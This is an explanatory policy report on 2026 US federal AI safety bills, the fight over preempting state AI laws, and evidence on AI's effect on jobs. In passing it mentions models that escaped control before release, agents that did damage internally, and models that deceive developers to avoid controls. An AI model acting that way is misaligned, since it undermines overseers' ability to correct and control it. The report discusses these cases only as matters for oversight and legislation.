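Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter *Transformer*, compares the revision with two newer proposals, Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the House's SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

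The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It keeps the independent verifiers but sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally signed on to it, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

Schiff, a California Democrat, would go further and require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verifiers would test the models. Hashim and colleagues described this as a full licensing system that would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law.

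Schiff had explained part of the reasoning in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He called "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" one of the most promising ideas he had heard, and said Congress would have to legislate to require them at every company. He compared the moment with social media, where he thinks Congress failed by leaving companies to regulate themselves.

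The SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats, Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Their outline, published on 19 November, includes safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties. A discussion draft was out by early December. Maloy said companies should "show they've done their homework" before wide release, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

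Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test each model before the developer used it internally and again before release. Testing before internal use matters because a model can do damage before any customer has access to it, as OpenAI's agents did. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

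The draft is also the first of these bills to address the speed of AI development directly. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how quickly a developer's models gain capabilities or how much computing power and other resources go into them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues concluded that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research, in which models develop their successors without people.

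Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, a delay that has been called the bill's biggest problem. The commerce secretary, however, would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency halting orders.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for

Amodei set out his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause but wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal framework, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, analysed in June.

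| Company proposal | Nearest provision in the bills |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: mandatory risk assessments | The July FRONTIER Act requires large developers to assess each model against their own risk thresholds |
| Anthropic: outside testing | The Energy Department tests in S. 2938; independent verifiers in the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts |
| Anthropic: evaluators inside the laboratories | The SAFE AI Act, with government staff |
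| Anthropic: government power to block risky training | Emergency orders in the July FRONTIER Act |
| Anthropic: a wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | CAISI's power in the SAFE AI Act to limit the growth of capabilities |
| OpenAI: evaluations for severe risks | All four bills, in different forms |
| OpenAI: third-party audits and comparable public reports | The July FRONTIER Act |
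| OpenAI: a "procurement gate" for government purchases | Neither S. 2938 nor the July FRONTIER Act |

Amodei's plan has most in common with the SAFE AI Act. Both would place evaluators inside companies and slow the use of AI to build better AI, though one would slow it with a fixed wait and the other with limits set by CAISI. A fixed wait is easy to check, but a developer could use the time to prepare to move faster afterwards. CAISI could set limits to suit each case, provided it could measure capabilities well enough to know when a company had broken a limit.

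OpenAI's audits and public reports are closer to the FRONTIER Act. Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman have since called for standards to keep people "in control of the future", but that aim is compatible with any of the four bills.

Anthropic had asked Congress for much less in October 2026, when *Politico* published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop dangerous models. Amodei's November plan is stronger on that point, but it is a summary of principles, which commits the company to less than legal text would. Members who want to know what Anthropic will accept should ask it to propose amendments to the SAFE AI Act.

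### One dangerous model under each bill

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in revenue and similar spending on AI finishes training a model above the 10^26 threshold. Its own tests show that the model could help an attacker break into a power grid's control systems and cause a disaster that kills hundreds. The company has not yet released the model, and the bill in question is fully in force.

S. 2938 would already have applied to the developer when it began preparing to train the model. If the Energy Department asked, the developer would have to provide the weights, its test results or anything else necessary for the programme. Federal testers would probably confirm the danger and write a report. The developer could then release the model, because it had cooperated. The department could warn Congress, but the bill would give it no power to stop the release.

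Under the July FRONTIER Act, a company with a dangerous model would first have to consult its own framework, which must explain how it decides whether to release such a model or use it internally. If the framework ruled out release, the company could be fined up to $1 million a day for releasing the model anyway. If the framework allowed release with certain safeguards, the company could proceed once they were in place. It would have to publish a report on the model's risks by the day of release.

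The government might not hear about the model immediately, because a bad test result does not meet the bill's definition of a "critical safety incident" and so would not trigger the 72-hour deadline. But the company's verifier would have ongoing access. If it concluded that the new model had made its earlier approval invalid, it would have seven days to tell the under secretary. If it saw an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then order the company to keep the model from the public but let approved security teams use it to find and fix weaknesses in the grid.

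Trahan's revised bill would also depend on a verifier's findings and on the government's willingness to use its blocking power. The developer would not have to show that its model met a federal safety standard.

Under the MONITOR Act, the developer could not put the model on the market until the government approved it. The government could refuse without proving that an attack was imminent.

The SAFE AI Act would involve the government earliest. Government evaluators would test a model before the company's own engineers could use it in their work. The company would have to meet the government's standards before releasing the model, and the commerce secretary could still block the release. If the model later broke into a power grid on its own, the victims could hold the developer liable. They would have a harder case if a human attacker had directed the model, because the draft's liability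 rule concerns unintended actions by the model.

### Approve first, or stop later

A licensing law keeps every new model off the market until an agency approves it, while an emergency power lets every model through unless the agency acts. With licensing, an administration that dismissed the danger could still approve every application, but it would have to make a decision and could be asked to defend it after a disaster.

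Licensing gives officials more opportunity to abuse their power, such as by demanding concessions unrelated to safety. The FRONTIER Act protects developers better against this through time limits, published final orders and court review, although the secretary could keep renewing an order against a company for as long as the courts allowed.

Audits give the government information it would otherwise lack, but they cannot stop a release by themselves, so they work best alongside a power to block one. A verifier's report would give the secretary a factual basis for an emergency order, which would be hard to defend in court if it were based only on rumours or a company's press release.

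### Regulatory capture and small firms

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He had made the same charge against Anthropic in 2025. Of the four bills, the MONITOR Act is the most open to that charge, because licensing tends to favour established companies. The danger with Anthropic's leaked draft is different because, according to Hashim, the company used its access to lawmakers to promote a law weaker than one already introduced.

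The July FRONTIER Act is less likely to protect the biggest companies from competition, because they would carry its heaviest duties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* quotes Obernolte saying the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". A start-up would have to hire an auditor only after spending $1 billion in three years, and a company that can spend that much can probably afford one.

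S. 2938 is much harder on small firms. It has no revenue or spending threshold, and it covers companies that substantially modify someone else's model. A small firm that adapted a large open-weight model for hospitals, for example, might have to join a classified testing programme or pay at least $1 million a day. Hawley and Blumenthal could fix this by adding a spending threshold or by applying the requirement only to the original developer.

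Developers could also capture their verifiers. The FRONTIER Act would have each company choose and hire its own verifier, and only a handful of companies would be large enough to need one. A verifier might not survive losing one of these clients, so it would have a strong reason to avoid harsh findings. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis.

Under the bill, verifiers would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report on that independence every year. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved proved too dangerous. But the verifier would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Perhaps nobody would take the work without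 this immunity, since one bad judgement could bankrupt a firm, but it makes the under secretary's willingness to revoke a licence the main check on a careless verifier.

The SAFE AI Act avoids this problem by using government evaluators. They would not depend on a developer's fees, though some might hope to work for that developer later.

### Delay and competition with China

The July FRONTIER Act imposes no general waiting period, so the argument about losing ground to China is a weak objection to it. A developer could publish its report on the day of release, and verifiers would work continuously without having to approve each model.

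The MONITOR Act could cause significant delay if the government decided slowly. Testing under the SAFE AI Act could affect research as well as sales, because companies use their newest models to write code and run experiments. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would have a similar effect. If American developers led Chinese developers by only six months, each wait could use up a third to a half of that lead, unless the Chinese developers also slowed down.

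Some of the same rules would help protect the US lead over China. The July FRONTIER Act would make large developers explain how they guard their model weights, which matters because a Chinese company that stole a leading model's weights would save years of work. S. 2938 could also create a security risk, since it could put copies of many companies' weights in the Energy Department. The department has long experience of guarding secrets at its nuclear weapons laboratories, but it would become an obvious target for spies.

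The July FRONTIER Act would apply to some foreign developers. It covers any company "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a large enough model, which would include a Chinese developer selling its services in the United States. A company that only published its model weights from Beijing would be much harder to fine or stop.

### Who would do the testing

S. 2938 provides no new funding, according to *Review* (2025) from Chemical Facility Security News, a blog on industrial security regulation. The Energy Department would have 90 days to start testing the country's most advanced AI systems, using its existing staff and money. Its powerful computers and scientists with security clearances give it a better starting point than most agencies have, but it would be competing for AI specialists with companies that can pay far more.

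Private verifiers would reduce the number of experts the government needed to employ, but they would have to recruit from the same small group. The under secretary would still need people who can tell good verifiers from bad ones, and the July bill allows for panels of outside experts to help. The supply of experts may be tested before Congress passes anything. Hashim and colleagues reported that a White House group called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

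Money alone would not solve the problem. The Institute for Security and Technology argued that the main requirements in OpenAI's blueprint, including evaluations and audits, "rely on methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". The bills have the same difficulty, which Amodei warned senators about in 2023.

This is the best argument for starting with S. 2938, whose testing programme would produce data and methods before Congress settled on permanent rules. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay could serve the same purpose if CAISI used the time to recruit staff and develop tests. But developers could build several generations of stronger models during the delay, so the early emergency power is very important to that bill.

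### Relying on what companies report

A coalition of at least 18 advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, asking them to let "the government, not AI companies," set mandatory safety standards. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), also called for compulsory independent audits. Its signers ranged from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They complained that companies had not been fully open about unreleased models that escaped control.

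The July FRONTIER Act meets the coalition's demand for audits but only part of its demand for standards. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but each company would choose its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Large developers would also write their own quarterly summaries for the government on risks from models they use internally, so a company that tested carelessly could honestly report that it had found no danger.

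For the largest developers, the bill would let the under secretary order an extra assessment at any time to check earlier findings. It would ban knowingly false statements in the public reports on new models. Developers would have to justify any redactions in those reports and give the under secretary a complete copy. Members of the public and a company's own employees could report serious incidents confidentially, but the July text does not protect employees from being fired for doing so.

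## Why do lawmakers disagree about overriding state AI laws?

A federal oversight law could either add to or replace the rules that states already impose on AI developers. Most Republicans in Congress and much of the industry want a single national standard. Most Democrats, along with some conservatives, want states to stay free to set stricter rules.

### What a national rule would replace

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the best-known state laws on frontier AI. In July 2025, when both were still bills, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained that they would require major developers to publish safety protocols describing how they assess and reduce risk and what security measures they use. Both became law later that year. Developers must report a serious safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. Neither state requires approval before a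 model's release. Illinois lawmakers passed a similar bill, SB 315, in May 2026.

States also regulate many other uses of AI, such as faked videos, imitations of musicians' voices and chatbots that talk to children. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A broadly worded federal clause could override many of these laws along with those on frontier AI.

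### The case for one rulebook

A developer usually sells the same model in every state, so one large state with strict rules can in effect set them for the whole country. The White House used this reasoning in its March 2026 legislative framework, calling AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon", Biometric Update reported. Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned of "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

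The interstate argument is a good reason for Congress to write a national rule, but a weaker one for courts to strike down state laws while no national rule exists. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that mainly affected farms in other states.

CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue its chief economist expects from faster AI adoption. The figure depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and no independent estimate supports it.

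Supporters also say that small firms cannot afford to follow 50 sets of rules. This objection has some merit for laws that cover ordinary businesses using AI, such as Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, but little for the frontier laws, because few small firms can afford to train a model large enough to be covered. The main federal bill of July 2026 would override the frontier laws but leave in place most rules for businesses that use AI, so it would do little for small firms.

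### The case for leaving states free

Opponents of preemption point out that states have passed binding rules while Congress has not. Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, made a conservative version of this argument in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children* (Blackburn, 2025). She wrote that states can respond quickly to a new problem, and Congress can later choose the best of their approaches as a national standard. Congress has begun to do this for frontier AI with the July FRONTIER Act, which has the same computing threshold as California's law and a very similar definition of catastrophic risk.

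A weak federal law could also leave the public with less protection than it has now. Brad Carson, a former Democratic representative who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), distinguishes between a federal floor, which states can exceed, and a ceiling, which they cannot. If Congress set a ceiling and a new danger appeared, states could not respond, and a stronger federal rule would normally need 60 votes in the Senate.

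Both parties are divided over whether federal law should override state AI laws. Among Republicans, Ted Cruz, Jay Obernolte and Brett Guthrie, the Kentuckian who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, favour an override. Rep. Chip Roy, a staunch Texas conservative, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Among Democrats, Maria Cantwell has defended state laws, while Lori Trahan, Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters backed a temporary override in exchange for federal safety rules.

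### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The bill was going through budget reconciliation, where the Senate's Byrd Rule bars provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. Cruz therefore rewrote the ban so that states would have to stop regulating AI if they wanted additional funds from a federal broadband programme, according to Inside Privacy. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted the change.

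The ban was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Sam Altman told Cruz's committee in May that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 sets of rules. Dario Amodei opposed the ban in *The New York Times* in June, arguing that ten years was far too long when AI was changing so fast. He was open to some preemption, and suggested that a federal transparency standard could eventually replace state laws.

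Legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to the ban. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators thought their states had useful AI laws and disliked the threat to popular internet grants. The Markup (2025) found that Republican dissenters also worried about faked videos, jobs and states' rights. In the House, Rep. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, threatened to vote against the whole bill unless the Senate removed the ban, according to CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025).

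Blackburn had more specific concerns, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which lets people sue over unauthorised AI imitations of their voice or likeness and matters to Nashville's music industry. Cruz insisted that his text did not affect that law. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, told Privacy Daily (2025) that "we've got to have uniformity" but wanted Blackburn and Cruz to settle the point. Axios (2025) reported that Blackburn offered a two-year pause that would exempt existing state AI laws, injury lawsuits and rules on children's online safety. She and Cruz then agreed on a five-year pause, with exemptions for laws on child sexual abuse material, the use of a person's likeness and deceptive practices.

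Critics objected that the exemptions protected only state laws that did not put a "disproportionate burden" on AI. ARI argued that many child safety laws, and even the ELVIS Act, could fail that test, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Children's safety groups were especially vocal, and TIME (2025) linked their criticism to Blackburn's change of mind. She abandoned the deal on 30 June, saying the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Washington Examiner, *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*).

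Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment from Blackburn, Cantwell and others to remove the ban. Only Thom Tillis voted no. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters of the ban also voted to drop it once the deal had collapsed. Many senators had rejected this particular ban, which would have taken powers from the states without giving the public federal protection in return. Cantwell said the result would help Congress work on "a new federal framework", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Guthrie promised to keep trying for preemption.

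### The December 2025 executive order

By November, Republicans were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). House leaders hoped to put it in the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out.

Trump then tried to act without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025, printed in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made three complaints about state laws. He said they formed a patchwork that was hardest on start-ups, that some of them forced "ideological bias" into models, and that some regulated business beyond the state's borders. The order put pressure on states in several ways:

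- **Lawsuits.** The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws.
- **Money.** The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws, and states with such laws would lose access to some broadband funds. Other agencies would consider similar conditions on their own grants.
- **Agency rules.** The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that change a model's truthful answers.
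- **Legislation.** Trump's advisers would draft a preemption bill for Congress, but it would spare otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI.

Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that a president cannot repeal a state law by order. When the FTC proposed in July 2026 that federal law could override a law like Colorado's, EPIC replied that the agency had no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

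The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, but the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court ruled. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have encouraged the change, though the state could have had its own reasons for rewriting a law that businesses disliked. Trump's order had less effect elsewhere. Six months after he signed it, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

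The White House sent Congress its framework on 20 March 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework would also stop states from penalising developers when other people use their models to break the law. Senator Marsha Blackburn released her own draft for "one rulebook" that month, combining a national standard with her existing bills to protect children and creators, according to her office. In 2025 she had defended state laws as a substitute for federal protections, but she was willing to override them if Congress supplied those protections.

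### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan based a much larger draft on a similar exchange. Their 269-page Great American AI Act, released on 4 June 2026, combined safety duties for frontier developers with measures on research, education and jobs. For three years it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still regulate how people and businesses used the models.

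Roll Call reported that the draft would override part of California's law on marking AI-generated content and the state's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish that from preemption. State attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards, although the Justice Department could take over a dispute by filing its own case.

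The federal draft was weaker than the state laws in some ways. It would exempt developers with revenue below $50 million entirely, whereas the state laws use revenue only to decide who has the heavier duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Its definition of a critical safety incident also left out models that deceive their developers to avoid controls. But its definition of catastrophic risk was broader, because the deaths or damage did not have to come from a single incident.

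House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the largest flight attendants' union gave it a "hard no", saying it would block responsible state laws for the benefit of a few billionaires. ARI was already running advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, against preemption. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought its protections were too weak to justify overriding the states.

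Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said the draft traded away child safety and civil rights laws "for nothing in return". That was an exaggeration, since the draft included audits and fines and did not override state laws on the use of AI. But development and use are hard to separate. If a state bans chatbots from encouraging self-harm, for example, a developer may have to train its model differently, and could argue in court that the state was regulating development.

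The draft also had critics on the other side, including NetChoice, an industry group, which said its audits could expose trade secrets. The White House had been sceptical of any bill with strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Trahan had given up state powers that her allies valued and still lacked firm support from the industry or the president.

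### The narrower clause in the FRONTIER Act

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the safety provisions before introducing them as the FRONTIER Act in July. The new clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and openness about catastrophic risk. States would keep their general laws, protections for minors, and rules for people and businesses that use AI. The Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. That makes the word "new" confusing, because a court could read the clause as leaving in place obligations that states had already imposed.

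Obernolte and Trahan also moved the federal rules closer to the state laws. They dropped the $50 million minimum for the lowest tier of developers, counted deception as a safety incident and restored the single-incident test.

These changes won over some safety experts. Before the bill was introduced, Bullock (2026) had called the June draft the best federal framework yet in *Congress Should Do Something*, but judged that its preemption made it harmful overall. In July he called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", according to the Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying*. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) also praised the bill but wanted state laws to remain until their federal replacements were ready. Otherwise, developers might be free of the state duties for a year or more before the federal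 ones began.

Most Democrats were harder to persuade. By October, many saw the bill as a nonstarter because it would override state AI laws, and party leaders resented Trahan for bypassing them, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, who were preparing their own bill, both said they disliked this one because of preemption.

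### What OpenAI and Anthropic wanted in 2026

OpenAI lobbied Congress and the states at the same time. Semafor reported that it was seeking matching state laws, which would give it much of the consistency it wanted from preemption even if Congress did nothing. Lobbying for a common text would also give it influence over the rules. A state could still amend its law later, so OpenAI had reason to keep asking for a federal override. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's federal blueprint described preemption in far more detail than the methods for measuring dangerous abilities. The blueprint was vaguest about liability for severe harm, though the institute thought liability would give the other duties their force.

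Anthropic's draft bill, leaked in October, would have overridden state laws on frontier AI but left child safety rules in place, much as the July FRONTIER Act would. The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim pointed out that the Commerce Department could not have set standards for what counted as a safe model, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. After criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

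That draft was compatible with what Amodei wrote in 2025, since he had always been open to a federal standard replacing state ones. The company opposed the moratorium, but that did not mean it would defend strong state laws against a weak federal law.

### From a ceiling to a floor

Trahan changed her bill again after the November elections. On 19 November she released an outline with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. The table shows how the terms have changed since 2025.

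| Proposal | What it would override | What states would keep |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most AI-specific regulation, for ten years | General laws that also apply to AI |
| Cruz–Blackburn deal, June 2025 | Most AI-specific regulation, for five years | Some laws on child abuse material, likenesses and deception |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on model development, for three years | Laws on the use and deployment of models |
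| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developer rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | General laws, rules on use, protections for minors |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Frontier AI laws and state orders suspending models over catastrophic risk | Child safety and some other laws |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | State laws weaker than the federal one | More protective state laws |
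| MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act draft, late 2026 | No stronger state laws | All stronger state laws |

With a federal floor, someone has to decide which law is "more protective". Suppose the federal law required incident reports within 72 hours, and a state allowed 15 days but imposed much larger fines. A court could compare the two laws as a whole, or it could strike out the state's deadline and keep its fines. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, so it was unclear who would make the comparison or how. Companies would gain a common national minimum, but they would still have to follow the strictest state's rules.

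Hashim and colleagues called the absence of stronger preemption from all three late-2026 bills "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

### Preemption as a bargaining chip

Developers want relief from state laws, and only Congress can reliably provide it, so Democrats can demand federal safety duties in return. That exchange gives companies that would otherwise oppose regulation a reason to support a bill, and it helps explain why Trahan included an override in June. The reported Senate talks between John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Cruz involved a similar one, with a federal duty to prevent catastrophic harm replacing state AI laws.

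If Democrats agreed to a permanent override of state AI laws in exchange for federal rules, companies would have much less reason to accept stricter rules later, even if the first ones failed. The three-year limit in the June draft would have partly addressed this problem, because companies would have had to return to Congress for an extension. But they might also have used those three years to lobby for a weaker replacement.

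The bills of late 2026 have probably only delayed this bargain. Even with majorities in both chambers, Democrats will need Republican votes in the Senate and, in practice, the signature of Trump, who has been asking for national preemption since 2025. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, said there would be no compromise unless Cantwell, who is due to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, got "serious about preemption".

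At least one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, has sponsored a bill that would leave stronger state laws in place, the SAFE AI Act. If other Republicans insist on an override, Democrats could delay it until federal rules are in force, as AVERI suggested, and make it expire unless Congress renews it. As states pass stricter laws, Democrats will have more bargaining power because companies will gain more from an override, but Democrats' allies in those states will also have more to lose.

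## What do lawmakers know about AI's effect on jobs?

The best measurements show AI having a much smaller effect on jobs than the forecasts members of Congress have quoted, in which it eliminates nearly 100 million American jobs. Payroll records up to June 2026 show no sign of economy-wide job losses, but employers are hiring fewer people in their early twenties for the kinds of work AI does best. Researchers disagree about how much of that decline AI has caused, and existing federal statistics are not enough to resolve the disagreement.

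### What Amodei and Altman said

In May 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He gave his own forecast in an interview, without a calculation for either figure. The forecast runs until May 2030, so it can't yet be proved wrong. Unemployment was still low in February 2026, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026).

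Lawmakers have made the forecast sound firmer than it was. In November 2025 Josh Hawley said "experts project" that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years (Sen. Warner's office, 2025). He did not name the experts, but the figures match Amodei's.

Sam Altman has been more reassuring than Amodei. In June 2026, in the week he met Bernie Sanders, he told reporters that "the impact on jobs has been less than many people in our field expected" (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting*). Some people in his field had expected a large impact, so even a substantial loss of jobs could fit that description. Amodei was still warning that month of massive unemployment alongside huge economic growth. Both could be right, since Altman was describing the effect so far and Amodei was predicting what would come. Semafor that month called the evidence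 of job losses so far ambiguous.

Both executives stand to gain from what they say about jobs. A forecast of mass displacement makes the technology look capable, and a reassuring remark helps a company that faces protests over its data centres. Members of Congress therefore need evidence from outside the companies.

### How a chatbot produced the figure of 97 million

Sanders is the senior member on the Democratic side of the Senate HELP Committee, and his staff published their own estimate in October 2025. In Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), they describe the calculation:

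1. They started with O*NET, a federal database of what people do in each occupation. It gave them 15,638 tasks across 774 occupations.
2. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, what AI and other machines would be able to do within ten years. The model put each task into one of four groups: no automation, automation with a person involved, partial automation or full automation.
3. They combined these ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as heavily as supplementary ones.
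4. They converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced and multiplied it by the number of people in that occupation in 2023.
5. They added up the results and got 97 million jobs, roughly three-fifths of US employment.

The main problem is the fourth step, which treats exposure as job loss. A job is exposed if AI could do some of its tasks. The staff's method gives a 40% loss for registered nurses, or 1.3 million jobs. If AI could do 40% of a nurse's work, such as keeping records and arranging appointments, a hospital might employ fewer nurses, or the same nurses might spend more time with patients. The outcome would depend on demand for care, the cost of the software and staffing rules, none of which the calculation includes.

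The calculation also leaves out new jobs, so it cannot test the staff's argument that AI might take those too. They reason that a displaced factory worker cannot retrain as a programmer if AI is already doing the programming. This is a serious argument if AI becomes able to do most work.

GPT-4.1 had no special information about what machines would be able to do in 2035. A different model or wording of the question might have produced different ratings, and the staff don't describe any check against human experts. The total also includes 89% of fast-food and counter workers and 47% of truck drivers. Automating those jobs would mostly require robots or self-driving vehicles, not chatbots.

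The staff acknowledged much of this, writing that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and calling their result "one potential future". But the headline of *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, from Sen. Sanders's office, put the figure at nearly 100 million without the caveats. Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) did report that the analysis relied on ChatGPT.

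Two estimates from the consulting firm McKinsey show how much the amount of work AI could automate can differ from the number of workers it might displace. Sanders's staff quoted its 2023 finding that AI and related technologies could automate activities that take up 60–70% of employees' time. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 11 million US workers in declining occupations (range 6–16 million) might need to find new kinds of work. They thought the economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaced, but the adjustment they described would still be hard, because only about one in seven of those workers could move with little or no retraining. Their estimate is also a projection and depends on how quickly employers adopt AI.

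### Counting layoffs

Some lawmakers cite layoffs as evidence of AI's effect on jobs. Sanders's staff listed Amazon's 27,000 job cuts since 2022 beside its chief executive's prediction that AI would shrink its corporate workforce over the next few years. That prediction does not show that AI caused the earlier cuts, some of which came before ChatGPT was released.

A report from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office (2025) cited 153,074 announced job cuts in October 2025 and more than 1.1 million for the year to that point. Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, took the figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts announced by employers. The totals include cuts made for any reason, including weak sales and mergers. They exclude reductions made by leaving jobs unfilled, where researchers have found the clearest change.

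### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), three Stanford researchers followed the same group of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time employees each month. Like Sanders's staff, they used an AI model's ratings of tasks, but only to sort occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed. They then counted the people actually on the payroll.

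Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This figure measures the gap between young workers in more and less exposed jobs, not the share of young people's jobs that AI destroyed.

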